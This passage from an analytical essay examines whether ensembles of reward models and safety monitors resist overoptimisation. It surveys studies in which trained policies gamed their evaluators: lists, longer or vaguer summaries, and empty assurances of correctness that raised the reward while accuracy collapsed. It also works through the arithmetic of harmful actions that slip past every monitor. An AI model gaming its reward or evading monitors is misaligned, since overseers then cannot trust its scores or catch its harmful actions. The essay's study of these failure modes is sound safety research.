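The lowest-score rule always beat a single reward model here, but it did worse than the mean except with the smallest reward models on the Reddit task, where it did slightly better. Choosing among 64 responses is fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, so there may have been little overoptimisation for the lowest-score rule to prevent.

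Reinforcement learning pushed the policies much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty, with weaker penalties allowing stronger optimisation. The next table gives T5-XXL's scores for the assistant task with the smallest reward models.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
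| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Scores fall at the end of every row, so every version overoptimised. Different pretraining reduced the damage far more than the cautious rule did. At the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tuning ensemble a little and made the pretraining ensemble worse. With reward models of 770 million or 3 billion parameters, the scores T5-XXL gave the pretraining ensembles never fell.

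These reinforcement-learning experiments used the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Only the best-of-n experiments used the lowest-score rule, so the results don't show how it performs under reinforcement learning. That is where the rule could help most, since it is meant to withstand strong optimisation.

### Features that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues examined the policies' outputs and found five ways in which the text had moved far from both the starting policy and the human data, even though T5-XXL's scores suggest that a varied ensemble of large enough reward models comes close to solving the problem.

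On the assistant task, about half the answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified these preferences. On the third task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary can easily look accurate because it makes few claims that could be false.

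These changes occurred under the mean of a pretraining ensemble, the most varied kind available. For most of them, policies trained against each member alone changed in the same way. If every member really does score a longer summary above a shorter one, the lowest-score rule can't prevent the change. Suppose every member i gives y′ a higher score than y. Whichever member gives y′ its lowest score, that same member gives y a still lower one, so

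min Rᵢ(y′) > min Rᵢ(y)

If every member prefers y′, the mean and the median also rank it higher. Subtracting the standard deviation can reverse that ranking, but only if the members disagree enough about how much better y′ is.

The evidence is weaker for lists. Only three of the five members produced policies that used lists about half the time. The other two may have rewarded lists less, and if so, the lowest-score rule might have limited the effect. We can't tell without a reinforcement-learning run under that rule.

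It is also somewhat uncertain how bad these outputs were. The researchers identified the changes by hand and measured how far they departed from the preference data, but they did not ask people to rate the new outputs, and a summary twice as long is sometimes better. They do give one clear case of a shared error, in which every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the user. I think overrating is the likely explanation for the rest, because the outputs departed so far from what annotators preferred, but this doesn't establish how much the members overrated them.

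The researchers attribute the agreement to how ensembles behave away from their training data. Members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad outputs, where the training data don't settle the answer. Optimisation can move a policy far beyond that region, to outputs where all the members extend the same pattern too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly warns that all members may err consistently on unfamiliar responses unless developers add information about those responses. Adding members with new seeds doesn't supply that information. The annotators' choices show a slight preference for length, so a sixth reward model trained on the same choices will probably learn it too. Afrin and Shihab write in their covariance analysis that different seeds or models do not guarantee different errors on the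 outputs that optimisation reaches.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Both studies appeared at peer-reviewed conferences in 2024. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimisation under every rule when they used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw some ensembles, with some penalty and large enough members, for which the scores given by a larger reward model never fell. The sizes of the penalties aren't comparable because the two sets of reward models score on different scales.

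Some of the remaining difference comes from the amount of training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, while most of Coste and colleagues' runs lasted 3,000. More of the difference probably comes from the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same gold model labels the training data and grades the policy. If it overrates long answers, the ensemble members will learn to overrate them too, the policy will write longer answers, and the gold model will record an improvement. The test therefore can't detect mistakes that the ensemble shares with the gold model.

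The test can detect errors that the members add when they imitate the gold model, for instance because they are small or because some labels are wrong. Random wrong labels don't consistently favour any feature, so they give the members less of a shared error to learn than a bias that runs through human judgements would. The setup is therefore a good test of whether ensembles remove accidental errors, but a poor one for systematic errors.

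The gold model did catch some gross failures. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with cautious rules wrote more sensible answers, but across best-of-n and PPO, answers produced under the two cautious rules put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles away. One example isn't enough to establish that the members rewarded invented detail, and a small policy may not know the distance. Still, the example illustrates a kind of error that five small reward models with the same training could easily all miss.

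Eisenstein and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem, since T5-XXL was trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble members. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to judge which of two responses was better. Ensembles still beat single reward models by this measure. It also showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from the starting model. PaLM 2 has its own biases, but they are less likely to match those of the ensemble.

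Together, the two studies suggest that some member often avoids an error that depends on the seed, so a cautious rule helps. But if the training data lead the members to score a feature highly, there is little evidence that any of them stays correct once a policy exploits that feature hard enough.

### What averaging more members can achieve

A theorem from 2026 makes the same division between errors that differ and errors that members share. It appears in a preprint from Apple, which had not gone through peer review, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They study the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength λ. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each output y by a factor proportional to

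exp(R(y)/λ)

Overrating an output by e points therefore multiplies its weight by exp(e/λ), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With λ = 1, an error of 5 points multiplies the weight by about 148. With a weaker penalty of λ = ½, the same error multiplies it by about 22,000, which makes the same reward model much more dangerous.

The theorem concerns the mean of n reward models and makes three assumptions:

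1. The reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs.
2. Their scores, and the true rewards, stay within fixed limits.
3. On every output, the scores that the distribution produces average out to the true reward.

Under these assumptions, the true reward of the policy that maximises the averaged score approaches that of the ideal policy as the number of members, n, grows. The bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many members halves it.

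Monteiro Paes and colleagues first prove that the shortfall is at most a constant that depends on λ times the typical error of the averaged score on the starting policy's outputs. They then use the fact that independent errors that average to zero partly cancel, so if each member's error has a standard deviation of σ, the error of the average of n members has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

No member has to be correct for this to work, which makes the theorem quite different from the guarantee for the lowest score. What it needs instead is that the members' errors have no common direction on any output. Suppose every member overrates some output by b points, on top of an independent error with standard deviation σ. The typical error of the average is then

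√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose the reward models in an ensemble share a bias b, and each also has independent errors with standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square error of their average is then √(b² + σ²/n) for n members. If b is 2 points and σ is 4, this is about 4.5 points for one member, 2.7 for five and 2.04 for a hundred. It never drops below 2, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say they leave systematic bias to future work.

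The third assumption is especially hard to meet when members differ only in their seeds, because any error that comes from the shared dataset or pretrained model is then the same in every training run and so belongs to b. Training on comparisons adds another difficulty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that a reward model can fit people's preferences perfectly and still have errors of any size in its scores.

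The formula also helps to explain why the mean did so well in best-of-n sampling. If b is zero and the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16σ below the true reward. As the ensemble grows, the lowest score falls further below the true reward, while the mean becomes more accurate. The lowest-score rule therefore penalises good outputs that the members are uncertain about. If b is large and positive for a bad output, both rules can fail. The lowest score does better than the mean when several members badly overrate an output and at least one doesn't, because the errors are then poorly described as independent and of ordinary size.

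### Experiments since 2025

Newer experiments have used more capable models, but most optimise the mean. In the January 2026 preprint *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They asked a language model whether each solution was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward, without checking the answers. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training on the true answers.

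When training continued long past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers, whose parameters stayed fixed. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, and the policy again found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators scored highly.

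This tests the mean, not the lowest score, and "most" leaves open the possibility that one evaluator still gave "Yes" a low probability. But a single low probability reduces the average more when logarithms are averaged than when probabilities are. Suppose three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%. The ordinary average is about 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 31%, so the solution scores lower than one to which all four give 50%. One evaluator could therefore already lower the score substantially, and the collapse happened anyway. This is some evidence against the lowest-score rule, but it doesn't settle how that rule would have performed. One of the four evaluators was also the policy being trained, so the ensemble was less independent than its size suggests.

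Showing the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems worked better. Rentschler and Roberts tried this in a separate run in which the model judged itself. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had answers to only 1%. The result comes from one kind of task, in which every problem has a definite answer, so it may not carry over to judgements of helpfulness or harm.

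Another approach produces a single score instead of separate ones. In *UMM-RM*, a preprint first posted in December 2025, Fu and Xue (2026) start from one language model and make eight copies, called experts, of some of its internal layers. One expert is always active, and a router chooses which of the other seven process each word or part of a word. After training the model on human preferences, they merge the experts into a single reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Because it gives only one score, no single expert can block an output, and the lowest-score guarantee doesn't apply.

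Fu and Xue compared the merged model with ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, combining each ensemble's scores by the mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty. In PPO training, versions of the merged model that had used four or six routed experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than any of the ensembles. The merged model's gold score still declined after its peak, so the model did not eliminate overoptimisation either.

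This is weak evidence about the lowest-score rule. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could share their errors and fail to reveal them. The reward models were also weak, so the ensemble was far from having a correct member. On comparisons of helpfulness, the single reward model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the lowest-score ensemble was right 54.8% of the time.

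*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, used a much larger policy, with 14 billion parameters, and again optimised it against the mean score of the reward models, here three with 1.7 billion parameters each. The researchers report that policies which had stayed closer to their starting model in earlier training suffered more overoptimisation later. They compared only three settings, and they call the perfect ordering of the results statistically significant at the 5% level. That can't be right, because three results fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way.

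A brief search found no tests of the lowest-score rule from 2025 or 2026 that used larger reward models than Fu and Xue's. In the tests described here, the largest ensemble members are the 3-billion-parameter models that Eisenstein and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, and the largest used in reinforcement learning are Coste and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models. The evidence that one member will stay correct under strong optimisation comes mostly from small models and from gold models that may share their mistakes. A more decisive experiment would train a policy for a long time against the lowest score from large, differently pretrained reward models, and have people or executable tests judge the results.

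## Can the members' own scores reveal an error they all share?

A shared error would do less harm if developers could detect it before a policy exploited it. An ensemble by itself provides only its members' scores, so developers can see only how high the scores are and how much they differ. If separately built members rarely made the same mistake, agreement among them would be strong evidence that they were right. Software engineers relied on a similar idea decades before reward models existed, and their theory of how it fails applies to reward models and monitors with little change.

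### Why separately built programs fail together

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote over the outputs. Its advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how this assumption can be false even if the programmers never communicate.

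Imagine everyone who could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this quantity as the difficulty of the input. If we draw two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

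The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together on 0.01% of them. If all the failures occur within a hard tenth of the inputs, where θ is 10%, two programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times as often. Five programs then all fail on one input in a million, compared with one in ten billion under independence.

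Extra members still help in this example, because 90% of programmers succeed even on the hard inputs. But if every programmer fails on some inputs, the rate at which all members fail can't drop below the share of such inputs, however many members are added. A majority vote can fail more often than a single program even on inputs where some programs succeed. Where 70% of programs fail, a majority vote among three fails 78% of the time.

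For reward models, θ(x) is the share, among all the models a developer might have trained, that would overrate output x. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, but optimisation moves a policy towards outputs for which θ is high.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

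Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. By these counts, two programs drawn at random from the 27 would fail together on about 13 cases per million, compared with about 0.4 if failures were independent.

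About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. The programmers made the same mistakes without copying one another, because parts of the problem were easy for anyone to get wrong.

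Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment showed only that the programs' failures weren't independent for this problem, so a calculation based on independence would overstate the reliability of a combined system. It didn't show that combining programs is useless, and no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case. Judged against the 28th program, six of the 27 were correct on every case. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment would have missed a fault common to all 28, though they thought such a fault very unlikely.

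### How similar the mistakes of language models are

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers use much of the same text and many of the same methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
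|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed, compared with 60% for an average pair.

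Random choice is a weak baseline for this agreement, because good models can rule out the implausible options and be left with the same tempting one. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how people write multiple-choice questions. Even so, agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

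Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, which are closer to what a reward model produces. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because a careless human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

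Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what such similarity does to judges. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply by being right. In its simplest form it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors are independent. If they instead match in this way on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

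Nine language models then judged the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects the accuracy of the models being judged, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, marked 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple-choice, so that the researchers could check the answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

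The likely mechanism is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and fixed sets of questions, so they show how often errors coincide before anyone searches for outputs that exploit those errors.

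### Shared errors, individual errors and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab connect this kind of similarity to optimisation in their preprint. In the simplest version of their model, all J members have errors of the same size, and the error of member j on a response has two parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Here c is the shared part, which is the same for every member, and uⱼ is the individual part. The parts are independent of one another, and each averages to zero over the responses to a prompt. As with a constant shared bias, averaging shrinks only the individual part, and the averaged score has an error variance of

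Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Now measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Its expected value is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The variance of the members' scores doesn't depend on an error they all share equally. If every member overrates a response by another 5 points, every score and the mean rise by 5, so each score stays the same distance from the mean. A variance penalty therefore can't remove a shared error, and neither can taking the mean or the lowest score.

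A convenient summary is the effective number of members, which is how many independent members would reduce error as much as the actual ones do. If r is the average correlation between two members' errors, it equals

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Five members with r = 0.6 have an effective number of 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more members of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7. The formula comes from survey sampling, and researchers have used it to assess panels of language-model judges.

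Disagreement can mislead a developer choosing between two ensembles, because the one whose members agree more closely can be less accurate. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1. With r = 0.6, five members have an expected disagreement of 0.32, and their average has an error variance of 0.68. Five independent members have a higher expected disagreement, 0.8, but their average has an error variance of 0.2.

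Disagreement among members can point to ambiguous prompts, or to outputs that only some members overrate, which are the cases where the cautious rules helped Coste and colleagues. But it is a poor guide to error in general. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes, and choosing examples to label by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

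### How much the best of K candidates gains from error

Suppose a developer draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the averaged error. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winner's expected overrating is at most

√(2v ln K)

apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so it is enough to bound that. For any positive λ, the expected largest error is at most

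(ln K)/λ + λv/2

and choosing λ = √(2 ln K / v) makes this as small as possible, which gives the result.

| Evaluator | Error variance v | Effective number | Bound for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Five judges, r = 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Five independent judges | 0.2 | 5 | 1.4 |

Using five correlated judges instead of one lowers the bound by less than a fifth, while five independent judges would more than halve it. The bound is slightly loose, since the largest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors from a single judge averages about 2.5 standard deviations. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the bound by only about 40%.

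An overrated winner may still be the best candidate, so Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss, which is how much worse the winner is than the best of the K candidates. The winner's error must exceed the best candidate's error by at least this loss. The loss therefore can't be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest errors, and its expected value is at most 2√(2v ln K).

The theorem covers averages with fixed weights, which excludes the lowest-score rule. Its first half still holds for that rule, because the lowest score never exceeds the mean and so can't overrate the winner by more than the largest error in the mean. The bound on lost quality does not extend to it, because one member may badly underrate the best candidate.

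The result depends most on the assumption about extreme errors, which rules out the few enormously overrated outputs behind the worst overoptimisation. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors remain well behaved given everything the search has learned. They don't claim that it covers training in which the policy keeps changing in response to its evaluators. The bound also requires v, which includes the variance of the shared error, and that variance can't be determined from the scores.

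### Why the scores cannot confirm that a member is correct

As before, each score is the sum of true quality, a prompt offset and an error: Rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ. Now choose any quantity h that depends on the response, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every member's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ = Rⱼ

The true quality and the shared error have both changed, but every score is the same as before. A developer therefore can't tell the two situations apart using the scores or anything calculated from them, including their disagreement, their correlations and how they change during training.

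Suppose half the responses to a prompt are long and half are short, and every member scores the long ones 8 and the short ones 6. Those scores could be correct, or the long responses could be worth 5 and the short ones 9, with every member biased toward length. The average true value is 7 either way, so even someone who knew the average quality of the responses couldn't tell which case was true. Optimising for long answers improves the policy in the first case but makes it worse in the second, even though every member's scores rise. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries grew longer, which could have produced scores like these.

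For the same reason, without some limit on what the true values can be, the members' scores can neither confirm nor refute that a member is correct. Any set of scores, on any number of outputs, is compatible with both possibilities. If the true value of each output equals member 1's score, then member 1 is correct everywhere, and the strongest assumption holds. If the true value of each output is one point below the lowest score any member gives it, then all the members overrate every output, and even the weakest assumption fails.

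Yes-or-no verdicts are a partial exception. If two monitors disagree about whether an action is harmful, one of them must be right, though their verdicts don't show which. The monitors can therefore all be wrong only when they all agree, and their agreement doesn't show whether they are right.

Extra assumptions can get around the limit. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, a method that treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences that the judges share, and separates the two without any correct labels. It works if quality and the hidden influences affect the scores the way its model assumes. The developer can't confirm that assumption from the scores, so they have to justify it on other grounds.

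### Two outside measures of quality

The alternative is to use outside evidence, such as human ratings or a stronger model. Afrin and Shihab show that the noise in a single imperfect measure looks exactly like an error all the members share. Suppose the measure reports q + η, where q is the true value and η is random noise with variance τ². Judged against this measure, member j's error appears to be eⱼ − η, so the same noise enters every member's apparent error.

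Noise in the outside measure can make the effective number of judges look much smaller than it is. Five independent judges with unit error variance have a true effective number of 5. If the outside measure is as noisy as one judge, it contributes half the variance in each judge's apparent error. The apparent correlation between judges is then 0.5, and the effective number seems to be about 1.7. The correlation of 0.65 in the résumé ratings may be inflated for the same reason.

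Their remedy is to use two outside measures, with noise η₁ and η₂. For each response, the developer works out the ensemble's apparent error against each measure and multiplies the two. If e is the true error of the averaged score, the product is

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the two noises are independent of each other and of e, the last three terms average to zero. Even if both measures are inaccurate, this leaves the average of e², which is the variance of the ensemble's error, including its shared part.

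The estimate relies on the two measures' errors being independent of each other and of the ensemble's shared error. If both measures make the same mistakes, the last term doesn't vanish, and the ensemble looks worse than it is. It is more dangerous for the ensemble to look better than it is, which happens if the first measure shares the ensemble's error c, perhaps because its developers trained it on the same preferences. Then c cancels in the first bracket, and the estimate contains none of the shared error, however good the second measure is. No calculation on the scores can establish independence, so the developer has to argue for it from how the measures work. Afrin and Shihab recommend using different kinds of measures, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

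Two reward models from different families were compared as possible outside measures. Their rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended to put the responses in opposite orders. Developers most need outside measures on open-ended prompts, because these have no exact checker.

Where an exact checker exists, the difficulty is getting enough data. Afrin and Shihab derive a version of the bound that doesn't assume normal tails but requires scores within a fixed range and a safe upper limit on the error variance. When they tried it on 80 pairs of responses from GSM8K, the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was valid but uninformative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

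### Tests on real reward models

In their first test on real models, Afrin and Shihab used up to four reward models from three families to choose the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models. They measured error against a reward model that they kept out of every ensemble.

| | SmolLM2: one model | SmolLM2: four models | Qwen-0.5B: one model | Qwen-0.5B: four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
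| Effective number | 1 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.49 |
| Overrating of the chosen response | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Shortfall from the best response | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The effective number of independent models among the four was about one and a half. Overrating fell by 33% and 46%, but the shortfall in quality fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore overrate responses considerably less without choosing much better ones. All these figures depend on the separate reward model. Noise in that model would make the effective number look lower, and mistakes it shares with the four would make it look higher.

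A second test used the correct answers to 120 GSM8K problems instead of that model. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and at least one solution was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting solutions by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct solution for 12 of those 44, compared with 13 when using the lowest of the five scores and 9 when using the best single model. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer the lowest score to the mean. It also provides little evidence about strong optimisation, since the generator was weak and the search was short.

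### How often every member fails at once

The lowest-score rule fails when all the members overrate an output together, but correlations describe only pairs of members. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more members, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the members are wrong together. The table illustrates this with two ensembles, each with four equally likely situations, and lists the members that are wrong in each situation.

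| Situation | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 only |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 only |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 only |

In both ensembles, each member is wrong half the time and any two members are wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation between their errors is zero. In the first ensemble at least one member is always right, while in the second all three are wrong a quarter of the time. If the errors are overratings, the lowest-score guarantee always holds for the first ensemble and fails in a quarter of situations for the second. A majority vote does worse with the first ensemble, where it is wrong three quarters of the time, than with the second, where it is wrong a quarter of the time.

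Chen also gives a more realistic model, in which all members fail on a share π of cases and otherwise fail independently with probability α. With n members, the rate at which all of them fail is

π + (1 − π)αⁿ

This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with two levels of difficulty, at one of which every member fails. If π is 2% and α is 10%, two members fail together on about 3% of cases and five on just over 2%. Adding more members cannot bring the rate below 2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations would predict that the rate keeps falling towards zero, so it becomes more misleading as the ensemble grows.

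Chen's preprint tests this on 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% to 2.3%. The gap was absent for pairs and grew with the number of language models. There was a gap in the same direction on programming problems, where all 18 language models tested failed on 5 of 63.

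Seventeen problems is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key would also count as failures by every model, so a few of them could account for part of the excess. The size of the gap also depends on the statistical method. Chen's earlier analysis used the wrong kind of correlation and found a 32-fold gap, which the preprint now calls spurious.

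*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found no such gap. There, a statistical model of the kind Chen criticises closely matched how often different numbers of 12 language models failed together on medical questions. The two results are compatible, because that group of language models was much smaller and the medical questions were multiple-choice. Chen found that the format makes a large difference. When 52 models were shown the answer options, at least one model answered correctly on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. When models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, they all failed on 10.

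This is partly because a large group of guessers will usually include someone who picks the right option. Such a group satisfies case-by-case correctness without helping the developer, much like the pair of monitors where one flags every action and the other flags none.

Since neither scores nor pairwise correlations determine the rate of joint failure, Chen recommends measuring it directly on a graded sample. This works well when joint failures are frequent. If a developer grades n outputs and finds none that every member overrates, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 graded outputs. Butler and Finelli describe a similar obstacle at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Engineers needed failure rates so low that no feasible experiment could justify assuming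 independence. For an ensemble of reward models, the developer also has to draw the graded outputs from the optimised policy and grade a new sample after each further round of training.

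## Do several monitors or judges do better than the best single one?

An ensemble may catch harmful actions that a single monitor would miss, even if a developer can't show that any member is always correct. For the any-flag rule, it is easy to calculate how many more harmful actions the ensemble catches and how many more false alarms it raises.

### The arithmetic of the any-flag rule

Suppose each of five monitors misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The ensemble misses a harmful action only if all five miss it, and it passes a harmless one only if all five pass it:

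harmful actions missed = 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

harmless actions flagged = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

In a million actions of which 100 are harmful, one monitor would miss about 20 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The five together would catch all 100 about 97% of the time but raise about 49,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 490 would be for a harmful action, so audited blocking, which requires someone to investigate each disputed block, would take a lot of work.

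The very low miss rate depends on the monitors' misses being independent. Suppose instead that 5% of harmful actions get past every monitor, that each monitor still misses 20% overall, and that the remaining misses are independent.

| Monitors | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if 5% deceive every monitor | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
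| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.06% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% | 4.9% |

If all the monitors miss the same 5% of harmful actions, adding more monitors can't bring the miss rate below 5%, but each one still adds false alarms. In that case, the fifth monitor raises about 190,000 extra false alarms for each extra harmful action it catches.

Shared errors on harmless actions have the opposite effect. If all five monitors wrongly flagged the same harmless actions, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. A developer would therefore like monitors that raise the same false alarms but miss different harmful actions, but has little control over either.

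### A fair comparison with one monitor

The five monitors raise nearly five times as many false alarms as one, so they would be expected to catch more. Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. A fair comparison is between the ensemble and the best single monitor with its threshold lowered until both raise the same number of false alarms.

The developer could also raise the members' thresholds until the ensemble flags only 1% of harmless actions. How much this helps depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, the scores of harmless and harmful actions might be normally distributed with the same spread, except that no monitor flags the actions that deceive all five.

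| Arrangement | Harmless actions flagged | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if 5% deceive every monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| One monitor, lower threshold | 4.9% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Five monitors | 4.9% | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| Five monitors, stricter thresholds | 1% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

With the shared 5%, lowering one monitor's threshold gives about 70% of the improvement that adding four monitors would. The ensemble still does better than the single monitor at either false-alarm rate. Stricter thresholds also avoid the 49,000 false alarms, since the five monitors can then miss 5.3% while raising no more false alarms than the single monitor did at the start.

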